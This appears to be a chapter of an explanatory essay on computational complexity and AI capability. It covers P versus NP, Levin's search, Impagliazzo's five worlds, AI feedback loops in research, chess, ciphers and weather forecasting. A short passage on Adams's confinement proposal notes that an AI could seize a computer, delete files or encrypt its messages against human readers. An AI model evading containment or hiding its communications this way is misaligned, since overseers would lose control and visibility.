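A fast algorithm for NP problems would also help with some problems that seem to lie beyond NP. One example is finding the smallest circuit that does the same job as an existing one. Checking a proposed circuit is hard because the two must agree on every input. But finding an input on which they differ is a problem in NP, so the algorithm would make that check quick. The algorithm could then also find the smallest circuit, because that would be a search with a quick check.

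Some problems would remain intractable even if P equaled NP. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess on n-by-n boards requires exponential time. Fischer and Rabin's bound for Presburger arithmetic would also hold, and undecidable problems would remain undecidable.

### A polynomial algorithm that nobody can use

P could equal NP without any practical algorithm existing. A polynomial algorithm that takes n^100 steps needs 10^100 steps at n = 10, while an exponential one that takes 1.0001^n steps needs only about 22,000 at n = 100,000. The polynomial algorithm is faster only when n exceeds roughly 17 million, where both take more than 10^700 steps.

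In the poll in Hemaspaandra's column, 68 respondents expected a proof that P equals NP to have a big effect on practical computing, and 50 did not. Richard Lorentz, one of the doubters, pointed out that the discovery that linear programming is in P had made little practical difference. András Salamon said the effect would depend on the result. He thought an algorithm for satisfiability that took n^2 steps would matter, but one whose running time was a polynomial with an enormous exponent would matter much less.

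A proof that P = NP might not even provide an algorithm. Donald Knuth, a pioneer in the analysis of algorithms, stressed in the poll that the question is whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, not whether anyone knows it. A similar gap already exists for some questions about networks, such as whether a given network can be built out of string without any closed loop forming a knot. A theorem by Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour implies that the networks that can't be built this way are exactly those containing a pattern from some finite list, and that a computer can check for those patterns in polynomial time. But nobody knows the complete list, so nobody can run the test.

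### Levin's universal search

There is an explicit algorithm that finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time if P equals NP. Leonid Levin announced it in the 1973 paper that contained his version of NP-completeness. Trakhtenbrot notes that the paper did not describe the method and that the result got less attention than it deserved.

Levin's method tries every possible program and gives shorter ones more time. In round k, a simple version runs each program of L bits on the instance for 2^(k−L) steps and checks whether the output is a solution. In round 20, an 8-bit program runs for 4,096 steps and an 18-bit program runs for four. Each new round doubles every program's time and adds longer programs.

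If some program of L bits finds and checks a solution in t steps, Levin's universal search finds one in roughly 2^L × t steps. The factor 2^L depends on the program, not the instance, so complexity theorists treat it as a constant. If P equals NP, some program of fixed length solves satisfiability in polynomial time, so Levin's search does too whenever a solution exists. If there is no solution, the search runs forever.

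The constant makes the method useless in practice. For a program of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text), the constant is 10^301, and trying every assignment would be faster for any formula with fewer than 1,000 variables. For a program of ten kilobytes, it is about 10^24,000. P could therefore equal NP, and computer scientists could have had a polynomial-time algorithm for half a century, without anyone being able to benefit from it.

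### Impagliazzo's five worlds

P versus NP is a question about worst cases. Impagliazzo wanted to show that typical instances matter too, so he described five possible worlds, each consistent with what theorists can prove. He illustrated them with a story in which Professor Grouse wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss cannot solve. Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards.

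| World | What is hard | Grouse's chances | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Nothing in NP, because P = NP or nearly so | Gauss solves every problem | Practically none |
| Heuristica | Some instances, but finding them is hard too | Grouse may need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss a day | Practically none |
| Pessiland | Many instances, but nobody can create them along with their solutions | Grouse can defeat Gauss but cannot give the answer either | Practically none |
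| Minicrypt | Reversing some easily computed functions | Grouse defeats Gauss and shows the answer | Signatures, and codes for people who already share a secret |
| Cryptomania | Breaking public-key codes | Grouse can share the answer with everyone except Gauss | Almost every kind |

A proof that P differs from NP would rule out Algorithmica but leave the other four worlds possible. Life in one of those four, Heuristica, would still be much closer to life in Algorithmica than to life in Cryptomania. To learn which world is real, theorists would also need to know whether typical instances are hard and whether people can create hard instances along with their solutions.

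Impagliazzo did see one important difference between Heuristica and Algorithmica. In Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem can depend on how long it took to think up. Suppose solving a problem always takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each problem arises from the solution to the last. If the first problem takes one day to think up and two to solve, the second takes three days to reach and six to solve. The solving time triples with each problem, so the tenth takes about 108 years to solve. A long chain of discoveries could therefore become infeasible even if typical problems were easy.

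General-purpose learning does not require P = NP either. In Pessiland, generic problem solvers would fail in most fields, but a computer could still learn to imitate an unknown efficient process from its inputs and outputs. Minicrypt and Cryptomania have functions that are hard to reverse, and people can use these functions to hide patterns from any efficient learner.

Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, although he called the evidence for public-key cryptography "fragile at best". Even in Cryptomania, only some ways of generating problem instances have to produce hard ones. The circuit formulas that SAT solvers handle in linear time could be easy in all five worlds, so researchers would still need to measure how hard particular problems are even if they knew which world was the real one.

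### Quantum computers

A quantum computer can combine 2^n candidate solutions in a single quantum state and test them together, but reading out the state gives only one candidate, normally at random. A useful algorithm must first make the correct answer much more likely to appear. In 1996, Lov Grover found a way to do this in about 2^(n/2) rounds. Other researchers proved that no quantum method that can only test candidates can do fundamentally better.

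Grover's method halves the exponent in the search time, as ideal alpha-beta pruning does in chess. At a billion rounds a second, a search over 100 yes-or-no variables would take up to 13 days, and one over 200 would take up to 40 trillion years.

Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors numbers much faster than the best known classical methods because it uses a repeating pattern in the arithmetic. But Aaronson says there is strong evidence that factoring is not NP-complete. A number's prime factors can prove either that it has a prime factor below a given limit or that it has none. If factoring were NP-complete, every map without a short tour would have a short proof that no such tour exists, and most theorists doubt that this is true.

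None of this proves that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently, because a quantum algorithm could still exploit some unknown structure in logical formulas. But in the 2019 poll, Shor and Aaronson both said they did not think quantum computers could solve satisfiability in polynomial time.

### What experts expect

The share of Gasarch's respondents who believed that P differs from NP rose from 61 percent in 2002 to 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019. Much of that rise probably comes from the way he asked. In 2002, 22 percent answered that they didn't know, but nobody did in 2019, when the form offered fixed choices. Among people who chose a side, the share was 87 percent in 2002, 91 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019. Among those Gasarch knew to have thought seriously about the problem, 99 percent believed in 2019 that P differs from NP.

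These opinions are informed, but the consensus could be wrong. In *our thoughts on pnp* (Ken and Dick, 2020), Richard "Dick" Lipton suggests that researchers may have guessed the wrong answer, and says that people finally resolved many conjectures by working in the right direction. The claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reason to take this seriously. In the 2019 poll, Paul Beame had considered it plausible that P differs from NP but a stronger version of that hypothesis is false.

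### The search for a proof

Theorists have shown that several kinds of argument cannot prove that P differs from NP. One kind consists of arguments that would still work if every program could consult an oracle, an imaginary helper that instantly answers certain questions. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that P equals NP with some oracles and differs from it with others, so no argument of this kind can settle the question. Trakhtenbrot points out that the Soviet mathematician Michael Dekhtiar's 1969 work already contained the construction of an oracle with which P differs from NP.

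Another barrier, known as natural proofs, comes from cryptography. Many attempts to prove that a problem is hard rely on finding an easily tested property that most functions have but easily computed functions lack. Such a property would let a program distinguish random data from the output of a secure cipher. This approach must therefore fail if secure ciphers exist.

AI systems began to contribute in autumn 2026. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had formulated in 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* explains the conjecture using the determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers. Both combine the same products, but the determinant subtracts half of them, while the permanent adds them all. For a 30-by-30 table, the determinant takes roughly 9,000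 multiplications, while the best general methods for the permanent take billions. The conjecture implies that no efficient method using only arithmetic operations can compute the permanent.

Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's formal proof, according to Root.cz. But РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic acknowledged no human mathematician had checked the work. Even if both proofs are right, they do not imply that P differs from NP, because ordinary programs can do more than arithmetic on whole numbers.

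Specialists disagree about how close a solution now is. Root.cz reports that Aaronson feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. РБК-Україна reports that Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the work could bring a solution closer, but that reaching one will probably require new approaches. According to a summary written by Claude and reproduced in Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough*, Ryan Williams, one of the specialists reviewing the claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, said computer scientists should give more weight to the possibility that P equals NP. Eurasia Review noted in December that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved.

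Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) quotes Aaronson as "virtually certain", based on several sources he considers reliable, that AI laboratories are withholding cryptographic "bombshells". RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* says there is no public confirmation that any model has broken widely used encryption. Breaking a cipher based on factoring would do serious damage, but it would not show that P equals NP.

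### Whether the answer matters for superintelligence

Impagliazzo expected a feasible algorithm for an NP-complete problem to give computers the abilities they have in science fiction. In the 2019 poll, Dmytro Taranovsky wrote that a fully effective algorithm could lead to human immortality in five years, or to world government in two if a power-seeking group kept it secret. He did not explain how, and the algorithm would not supply the biological data or physical control that those outcomes would probably require.

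Gwern considers the chance that P equals NP one of the least practical ways around a hardness proof. He quotes Aaronson's view that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but would not guarantee one. Adams's argument, however, depends on P differing from NP, since otherwise the barriers he describes might not exist.

A proof that P differs from NP should change forecasts about superintelligence very little, because both sides already assume it. A proof that P equals NP should also change them little if the only algorithm took n^100 steps. A practical algorithm, however, would remove the main obstacle in the complexity argument for every problem in NP, and would probably make AI systems much more capable. But people could run the algorithm on ordinary computers too, so it would not necessarily widen the gap between people and AI.

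## How much an advantage is worth when problems are hard

Complexity theory does not determine how far a machine could surpass people when hard problems remain hard for both. Critics such as Naam expect the lead to be small because each gain in ability is harder to achieve than the last. But how much this limits the lead depends on how steeply the difficulty rises, and even a small lead can decide a contest.

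### Naam's calculation and its assumptions

If a team of intelligence 1 builds a mind of intelligence 2, and the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, later generations level off at 4. (Naam's figure of 70 percent came from dividing by √2 where he should have multiplied.)

The ceiling also depends on every generation designing its successor from scratch. Real researchers start from what their predecessors worked out. Suppose instead that research accumulates, and that reaching intelligence I takes I² units of research in total. If the makers, at intelligence 1, did four units of research in one period, an AI of intelligence I does 4I, so

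d(I²)/dt = 4I

The left side equals 2I × dI/dt, which gives dI/dt = 2. An AI that starts with an intelligence of 2 reaches 4 after one period, 6 after two and 8 after three. Its intelligence grows steadily, with no explosion and no ceiling, even though the difficulty still rises with the square of intelligence.

| Research needed to reach intelligence I | If each generation starts again | If research accumulates |
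|---|---|---|
| Proportional to I | Intelligence doubles every generation | Exponential growth |
| Proportional to I² | Levels off at 4 | Growth at a constant rate |
| Proportional to I³ | Levels off at 2.83 | Growth like the square root of time |
| Proportional to e^I | Levels off at 3.15 | Growth like the logarithm of time |

Both columns assume a fixed amount of computing power. Gwern points out that with more resources, intelligence could keep doubling, though each doubling would take more than the one before. If the research needed grows with the square of intelligence, a million times as much research yields 1,000 times the intelligence. If it grows like e^I, where I is intelligence, the same increase adds only about 14 units. Gwern also objects to Naam's demand for "escape velocity", arguing that self-improvement could matter even if it eventually stopped, because it could stop at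 a level far above people.

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy presents a sceptical model in which intelligence has no upper limit but grows slowly. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it rises only like T log T over a time T, barely faster than a straight line. The post calls it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, and argues that the burden of proof is on people who predict an intelligence explosion.

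Nobody can yet say which of these models is right. The answer also depends on the units, because exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as Walsh observes. The novelist William Hertling compared the question to the Drake equation in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), a friendly rebuttal of Naam. The equation estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying factors that nobody knows precisely.

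### Steady gains from exponentially growing inputs

Sceptics have a stronger case when they cite measurements. As developers train language models with more computing power, the models' loss (how badly they predict the next token) falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that the graphs in OpenAI's 2020 paper on these laws make the returns look better than they are because both axes are logarithmic.

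If loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used in training, halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers had already halved the loss once with an increase of this size. A second halving would take another millionfold increase, and by the third, he said, "probably it's game over".

This is a serious example of diminishing returns, but NP-hardness does not explain it. The computing power required grows with the twentieth power of 1/loss, which is polynomial. Complexity theorists would call that efficient, although a twentieth power requires a great deal of computing in practice.

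Training a model to a given level of performance also takes much less computing power than it used to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. It also cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. Ord compares such savings to lowering the constant factor of an exponential-time algorithm, which computer scientists do not count as great progress. A single saving would change little, but savings that multiply every year can offset an exponential rise in the computing power required for as long as they continue.

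Each year, developers have trained leading models with four to five times more computing power than the year before. Efficiency has also tripled annually, so the combined gain is equivalent to 12 to 15 times as much computing power each year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes between five and six years.

Both trends could slow. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electricity, capital or economic growth may limit spending on computers. They also cite Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress was faster for large models (2.5 times a year) than for small ones (1.5 times a year). Some of the savings may therefore depend on building ever larger models, and would shrink if developers could no longer afford them.

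Loss is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests, and it rises by about 15 points with each tenfold increase in training compute. This relationship has stayed close to linear in the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. Each 15-point gain therefore takes ten times as much compute as the previous one, but equal gains in the index need not be equally useful.

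Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI helped software engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even a much smaller gain would mean that 16 points on the index separated a model of doubtful use to engineers from a useful one.

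### The strength of the feedback loop

If more capable AI makes AI research faster, progress could partly pay for its own rising cost. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that AI already speeds up the company's work, but that no system can yet design its own successor without people. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would become strong enough to sustain acceleration without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

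return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set the return to research at 1. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by e, about 2.72, adds 6.5 points on the capabilities index. The condition holds if each point raises research productivity by at least about 15 percent (1/6.5). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

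The best available estimate is lower, at about 9 percent per point (a fourfold gain spread over 16 points), which suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough. A research note for METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, calls the calculation "very loose" and says a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

Other reasonable inputs change the answer substantially in both directions. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would give only 2 to 4 percent per point. Even these figures may overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research also needs experiments, and faster coding does not supply the computers to run them. But the 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points,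 it would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold.

Some evidence suggests a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures come from companies that sell the models.

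A loop below the threshold can still make a large difference. At 9 percent per point, the loop has about 60 percent of the strength needed to reach the threshold. In the same model, a permanent 1 percent increase in research effort would first raise efficiency by 1 percent. The better AI would then add 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a reason to treat any such threshold with caution. The strength of the loop today does not determine its strength at higher levels of capability, so measuring it now can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The paper also shows that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time if each cycle takes some minimum time, such as the weeks or months needed to train a model, though growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Even a tenfold speed-up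 with no explosion would fit a decade of progress into each year.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. According to Cunningham and colleagues' *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), AI agents can cheaply test many ways of prompting a model, but find it harder to improve the first and largest stage of training, where it is expensive to learn whether a change works at scale. If two parts of a process cost the same and AI makes one free, the total cost falls only by half. The paper predicts that this will produce growth spurts, which end when the unimproved part makes up most of the cost.

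AI could get better at AI research without becoming equally useful elsewhere. It might improve rapidly at optimising code, where a program can check each result, but more slowly at tasks where success is hard to judge. The feedback loop in AI research could then accelerate while the effect on the wider economy remained modest.

### The distance between people and the best possible

The increasing computation needed for each improvement would keep machines close to human performance only if people were already near the point where further improvement takes an impractical amount of computation. People are closer to that point in some tasks than in others, and games include examples of both.

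In noughts and crosses, a careful child can always draw, so no machine can beat that child. Checkers is much harder, but its best players had little room to improve. The American champion Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved by computer that perfect play on both sides ends in a draw. Yampolskiy cites checkers as a case where no further improvement is possible.

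Chess turned out to have a great deal of room. The Elo system predicts a player's average score per game, with a draw counting as half, from the player's rating advantage d:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The strongest chess programs now have ratings roughly 800 points above those of the best people, though the comparison is approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs. An advantage of 800 points gives an expected score of 0.99, equivalent to 98 wins and two draws in 100 games. Even these programs do not play perfectly, and nobody knows how far they are from doing so.

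Chess does have the diminishing returns that the Princeton post describes. If every tenfold increase in searching added 137 rating points, as the last tenfold increase did for one self-taught program, an extra 800 points would take about 700,000 times as much searching. Yet programs became much stronger than people, partly by evaluating positions better as well as searching more. Diminishing returns therefore don't show that people are near the top of the scale.

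How fast a program appears to improve also depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of one player beating another. An 800-point lead corresponds to odds of 100 to 1. A program whose Elo rating rises linearly over time is therefore improving exponentially on the more basic measure.

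Route planning leaves much less room for improvement. Helsgaun's first tour of the Korean bars was only 0.09 percent longer than the shortest possible tour, so no intelligence could shorten it by more than that. A cleverer planner could help a delivery firm only by changing something other than the route, such as where the warehouses are or which parcels travel together.

### A new way to multiply matrices

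People may be far from the best possible result without knowing it, and a 2022 discovery in matrix multiplication is an example. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and training a neural network is largely matrix multiplication. The school method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks within a 4-by-4 matrix takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications.

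DeepMind's AlphaTensor adapted AlphaZero's learning method to search for matrix multiplication procedures, and found one that multiplies two 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications. It works only in an arithmetic whose numbers are 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Even in that arithmetic, nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 in half a century. Finding the smallest number of multiplications is NP-hard for the general class of problems that includes this one, so AlphaTensor made progress on one instance without an efficient method for all of them.

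Saving two multiplications out of 49 is a saving of only about 4 percent, but it compounds. A program can divide a large matrix into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, divide each block the same way, and save about 4 percent at every level. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has six levels, so the total saving is 22 percent.

The result is limited evidence of self-improvement, because neural networks don't use arithmetic with only 0 and 1, so this procedure does not speed up their training. In 2025 a later Google DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, did improve a matrix operation that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The company reported that the operation became 23 percent faster but total training time fell by only 1 percent, because training involves much other work.

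### When small advantages grow

A small advantage compounds when each gain adds to the base for the next. After 50 years, an investor who earns 8 percent a year has about 1.6 times as much as one who started with the same sum and earned 7 percent. Advantages at successive stages of a task also multiply. Gwern suggests that scientific output may depend on the product of qualities such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. If output is the product of ten such factors and an AI is 10 percent better on each, its output is about 2.6 times as large.

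Repetition can make a fixed advantage decisive. Gwern compared the world chess champion Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, with Komodo, the leading program of 2016, rated 3358. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches, because Carlsen is less likely to win a match by luck than a single game.

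In some contests the size of the lead hardly matters, and a runner who finishes a hundredth of a second ahead still wins the gold medal. Gwern argues that shipping is similar, because profits are only a few percent of revenue, so a company that removed the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes would have a major advantage. That advantage exists only if such waste remains, and a company whose routes are already within 0.09 percent of the shortest has almost nothing to gain from better route planning.

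Gwern's broadest example is the brain. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. A cat is not ten times as clever as a mouse in any obvious sense, so extra neurons probably bring diminishing returns, yet people dominate the planet. Neuron counts are a crude guide, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, and much of human power comes from knowledge that people pass on and add to. But that supports his wider point, because the ability to accumulate knowledge turns a modest difference between minds into a very large one between societies.

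Other advantages fade as people copy them. A firm that plans cheaper routes loses its lead if competitors buy the same software, and an investor's edge disappears once enough people use the same strategy. People can also learn from a machine's discoveries and use them, which narrows the gap between people and the machine. Soon after DeepMind published AlphaTensor's results, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved on one of its algorithms, finding a version that needed one fewer multiplication.

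How much a lead is worth depends partly on how long rivals take to catch up and how fast research moves in the meantime. If AI made research ten times faster at every company and rivals still took three months to catch up, a company's three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

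## Limits that hold for any intelligence

Some limits would remain even if machines became far more capable than people. They apply to people too, so they give people no advantage. The evidence is stronger for some limits than for others, and some are easier to get around.

| Limit | Evidence | Ways around it | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidable problems | Proof | Settle for a test that covers fewer cases | Perfect checks on arbitrary programs |
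| Problems that need exponential time | Proof | Accept good answers, or stick to small sizes | Perfect play in some games |
| Breaking a sound cipher | Conjecture, after decades of failed attacks | Steal the key or attack the device | Reading secrets and forging signatures |
| Long-range forecasts of chaotic systems | Proof for some equations, dispute about the weather | Correct the plan as events unfold | Plans fixed far in advance |
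| Facts that need experiments | Logic and statistics | Use existing data, or choose experiments better | The speed of science and medicine |

### Proofs about undecidable and exponential problems

No program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever delete a file. As in the Fischer-Rabin proof, a program could run any such test on itself and then do the opposite of what the test predicts. So neither an AI nor a person can have a perfect general test for harmful software. Both can still refuse to run any program they can't prove safe, but they will then reject some harmless ones.

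*Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) gives an example of a decidable problem that, like Presburger arithmetic, provably needs exponential time. In Linear Chess, the pieces fill a single row, with one side's on the left and the other's on the right. Only the two pieces at the border fight. The winning side replaces the loser with a piece of its own, which it chooses from a table of permitted replacements. Despite these simple rules, no method can work out the winner from every starting row in less than exponential time.

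Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem about chess on n-by-n boards also starts from an artificial game, as *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) explains. Two players each have a set of switches and must flip exactly one per turn. Logical formulas determine which settings lose. Other theorists had already shown that working out who can force a win in this game takes exponential time. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein built chess positions in which small groups of pieces act as the switches, so that White can force a win exactly when the first player can in the switch game. A fast method for chess would therefore solve the switch game quickly.

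This theorem is about an unusual kind of chess in which, according to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, each side has one king but more queens, rooks, bishops and pawns as the board grows. The task is to find the winner from an arbitrary position. Games can also be extremely long, since 100 switches have about 10^30 settings. Aaronson points out that if the rules limit the number of moves to a polynomial in n, the problem needs only polynomial memory. Theorists believe that the hardest problems of that kind take more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. Ordinary chess has a similar limit, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

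This theorem, like others about growth with n, does not limit play on the 8-by-8 board. Plus Magazine's *practice makes perfect* explains that perfect play must exist in principle because ordinary chess is a finite game. A program could look up the best move in a table of all 10^47 or so positions. Even at one entry per atom, the table would use nearly a thousandth of the atoms in the Earth, so nobody will build the whole table. Programmers have, however, completed the part that covers positions with seven or fewer pieces.

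A much shorter rule for perfect play might also exist. Fraenkel argues that the huge number of possible moves does not explain why chess seems hard, because even a moderate game of nim has more possible moves and is easy. In nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A game with 20 heaps of up to 999 counters each has 10^60 positions. Yet a player can win from almost any of them by writing the heap sizes in binary and leaving an even number of 1s in each column after each move. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), for example, the winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1.

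Programs already beat every human player on the ordinary board without playing perfectly, so whether perfect play is out of reach hardly matters to the debate about AI.

### Ciphers and quantum computers

Nobody has proved that any practical cipher is secure. Breaking a cipher is usually a problem in NP, and theorists haven't proved that any problem in NP is outside P, though they have proved this for some problems solvable in exponential time. The evidence that ciphers are secure is that skilled people have tried to break them for decades and failed.

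AES, the most common cipher for stored files and internet traffic, has keys of at least 128 bits. There are 2^128 possible 128-bit keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster would still need about 10 billion years.

These figures assume there is no shortcut. Cryptographers have looked for one since the late 1990s, and the best attack published by the early 2020s was only about four times faster than trying every key. If AI laboratories are withholding cryptographic discoveries, as Aaronson believes, the published record may be weaker evidence than it seems that no shortcut exists.

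A large quantum computer would break some ciphers but not others. The times below are based on a billion rounds of Grover's search a second, which is very optimistic because each round includes a full run of the cipher.

| Cipher | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|
| RSA | Breaks it with Shor's factoring algorithm |
| Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve ciphers | Breaks them with a version of the same algorithm |
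| AES with 128-bit keys | Cuts the search to about 585 years |
| AES with 256-bit keys | Cuts the search to about 10^22 years |
| Lattice-based ciphers that the US government standardised in 2024 | No efficient attack known |

The first two rows include the ciphers that protected most internet connections for decades. Replacing them now does not protect old messages, because an attacker can store encrypted data until a machine can decrypt it. Gwern lists this tactic among the US National Security Agency's methods.

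Attackers usually have easier options than breaking a sound cipher. One example is Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software, disclosed in 2014. The software let one computer test its connection to another by sending a short message and its length, which the other computer would use to send the message back. The software did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one letter, state that it was 64,000 letters long, and receive whatever came next in the other computer's memory, sometimes including secret keys. Attackers can also trick or bribe someone who has the key.

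Adams's proposal to confine AI with computationally hard problems has a weakness. A cipher can stop an agent from reading a file, but an agent that gains control of the computer can still delete the file and may find the key there. An AI could also encrypt its own messages so that people couldn't read them.

### Chaos and the two-week limit

Chaotic systems are hard to predict even with unlimited computing power, because small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If δ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ is the rate of growth, the forecast remains useful for a time

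t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days (so λ is about 0.35 per day), and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 3.2 degrees. That takes five doublings, or ten days. Making the initial measurement a thousand times more accurate adds about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds about 20 more. Similarly, each thousandfold increase in computer speed adds roughly the same number of levels to a search tree.

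The weather may have a stricter limit, because the formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features 500 kilometres across to features 1,000 kilometres across, half as long to spread from 250 to 500 kilometres, and so on, with the time halving whenever the size halves. However small the original error, the total time of 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... days never exceeds ten days, so better instruments would never extend the forecast beyond that. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, though people often use the term for chaos in general.

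Meteorologists have long put the actual limit on weather forecasting at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 study of an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. More detailed simulations have since suggested limits of about 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

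### What machine-learned forecasts achieve

Traditional weather models solve the equations of physics. Newer models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that, once trained, these networks run up to 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than traditional models.

AI weather models are also often more accurate. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, gives preliminary figures for 13 Atlantic storms. Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts misplaced storms by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physics model. The comparison left out the European model, which has long been the benchmark. RTTNews' *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts*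 (2026) reports that a later Google model beat both the US and European systems in tests of temperature, wind speed and humidity. Semafor's *AI weather startup outperforms official forecasts* relays a much bolder claim, that WindBorne's five-day forecasts are as accurate as the best physics models' one-day forecasts. That claim needs independent confirmation.

Neural networks can forecast the weather from past data, which some scientists had thought was hopeless. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) recall an estimate that it would take 10^30 years of records. That estimate applies only to one crude method, which is to search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. A neural network instead learns how weather changes in general, and can apply what it learns from one region to another.

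These achievements all fall within two weeks. To find out whether longer forecasts are possible, Vonich and Hakim took 732 forecasts by GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, from throughout 2020. They used gradient descent to adjust each starting state until the forecast matched the actual weather as closely as possible. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors, but they improved every forecast and reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In 61 cases that the researchers tuned over 32 days, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

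Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because the tuning used data on the weather that followed. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast.

Tiny errors also do not grow especially fast in GraphCast, so it lacks the butterfly effect. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this may be realistic, and that small-scale errors may have little influence on large-scale weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' explanation is that the training data leave out the small, fast processes in which errors grow quickest. They tested this on a simplified system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly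 effect. A network of the same design trained on every variable at every time step showed rapid error growth, and its forecasts were about seven times worse.

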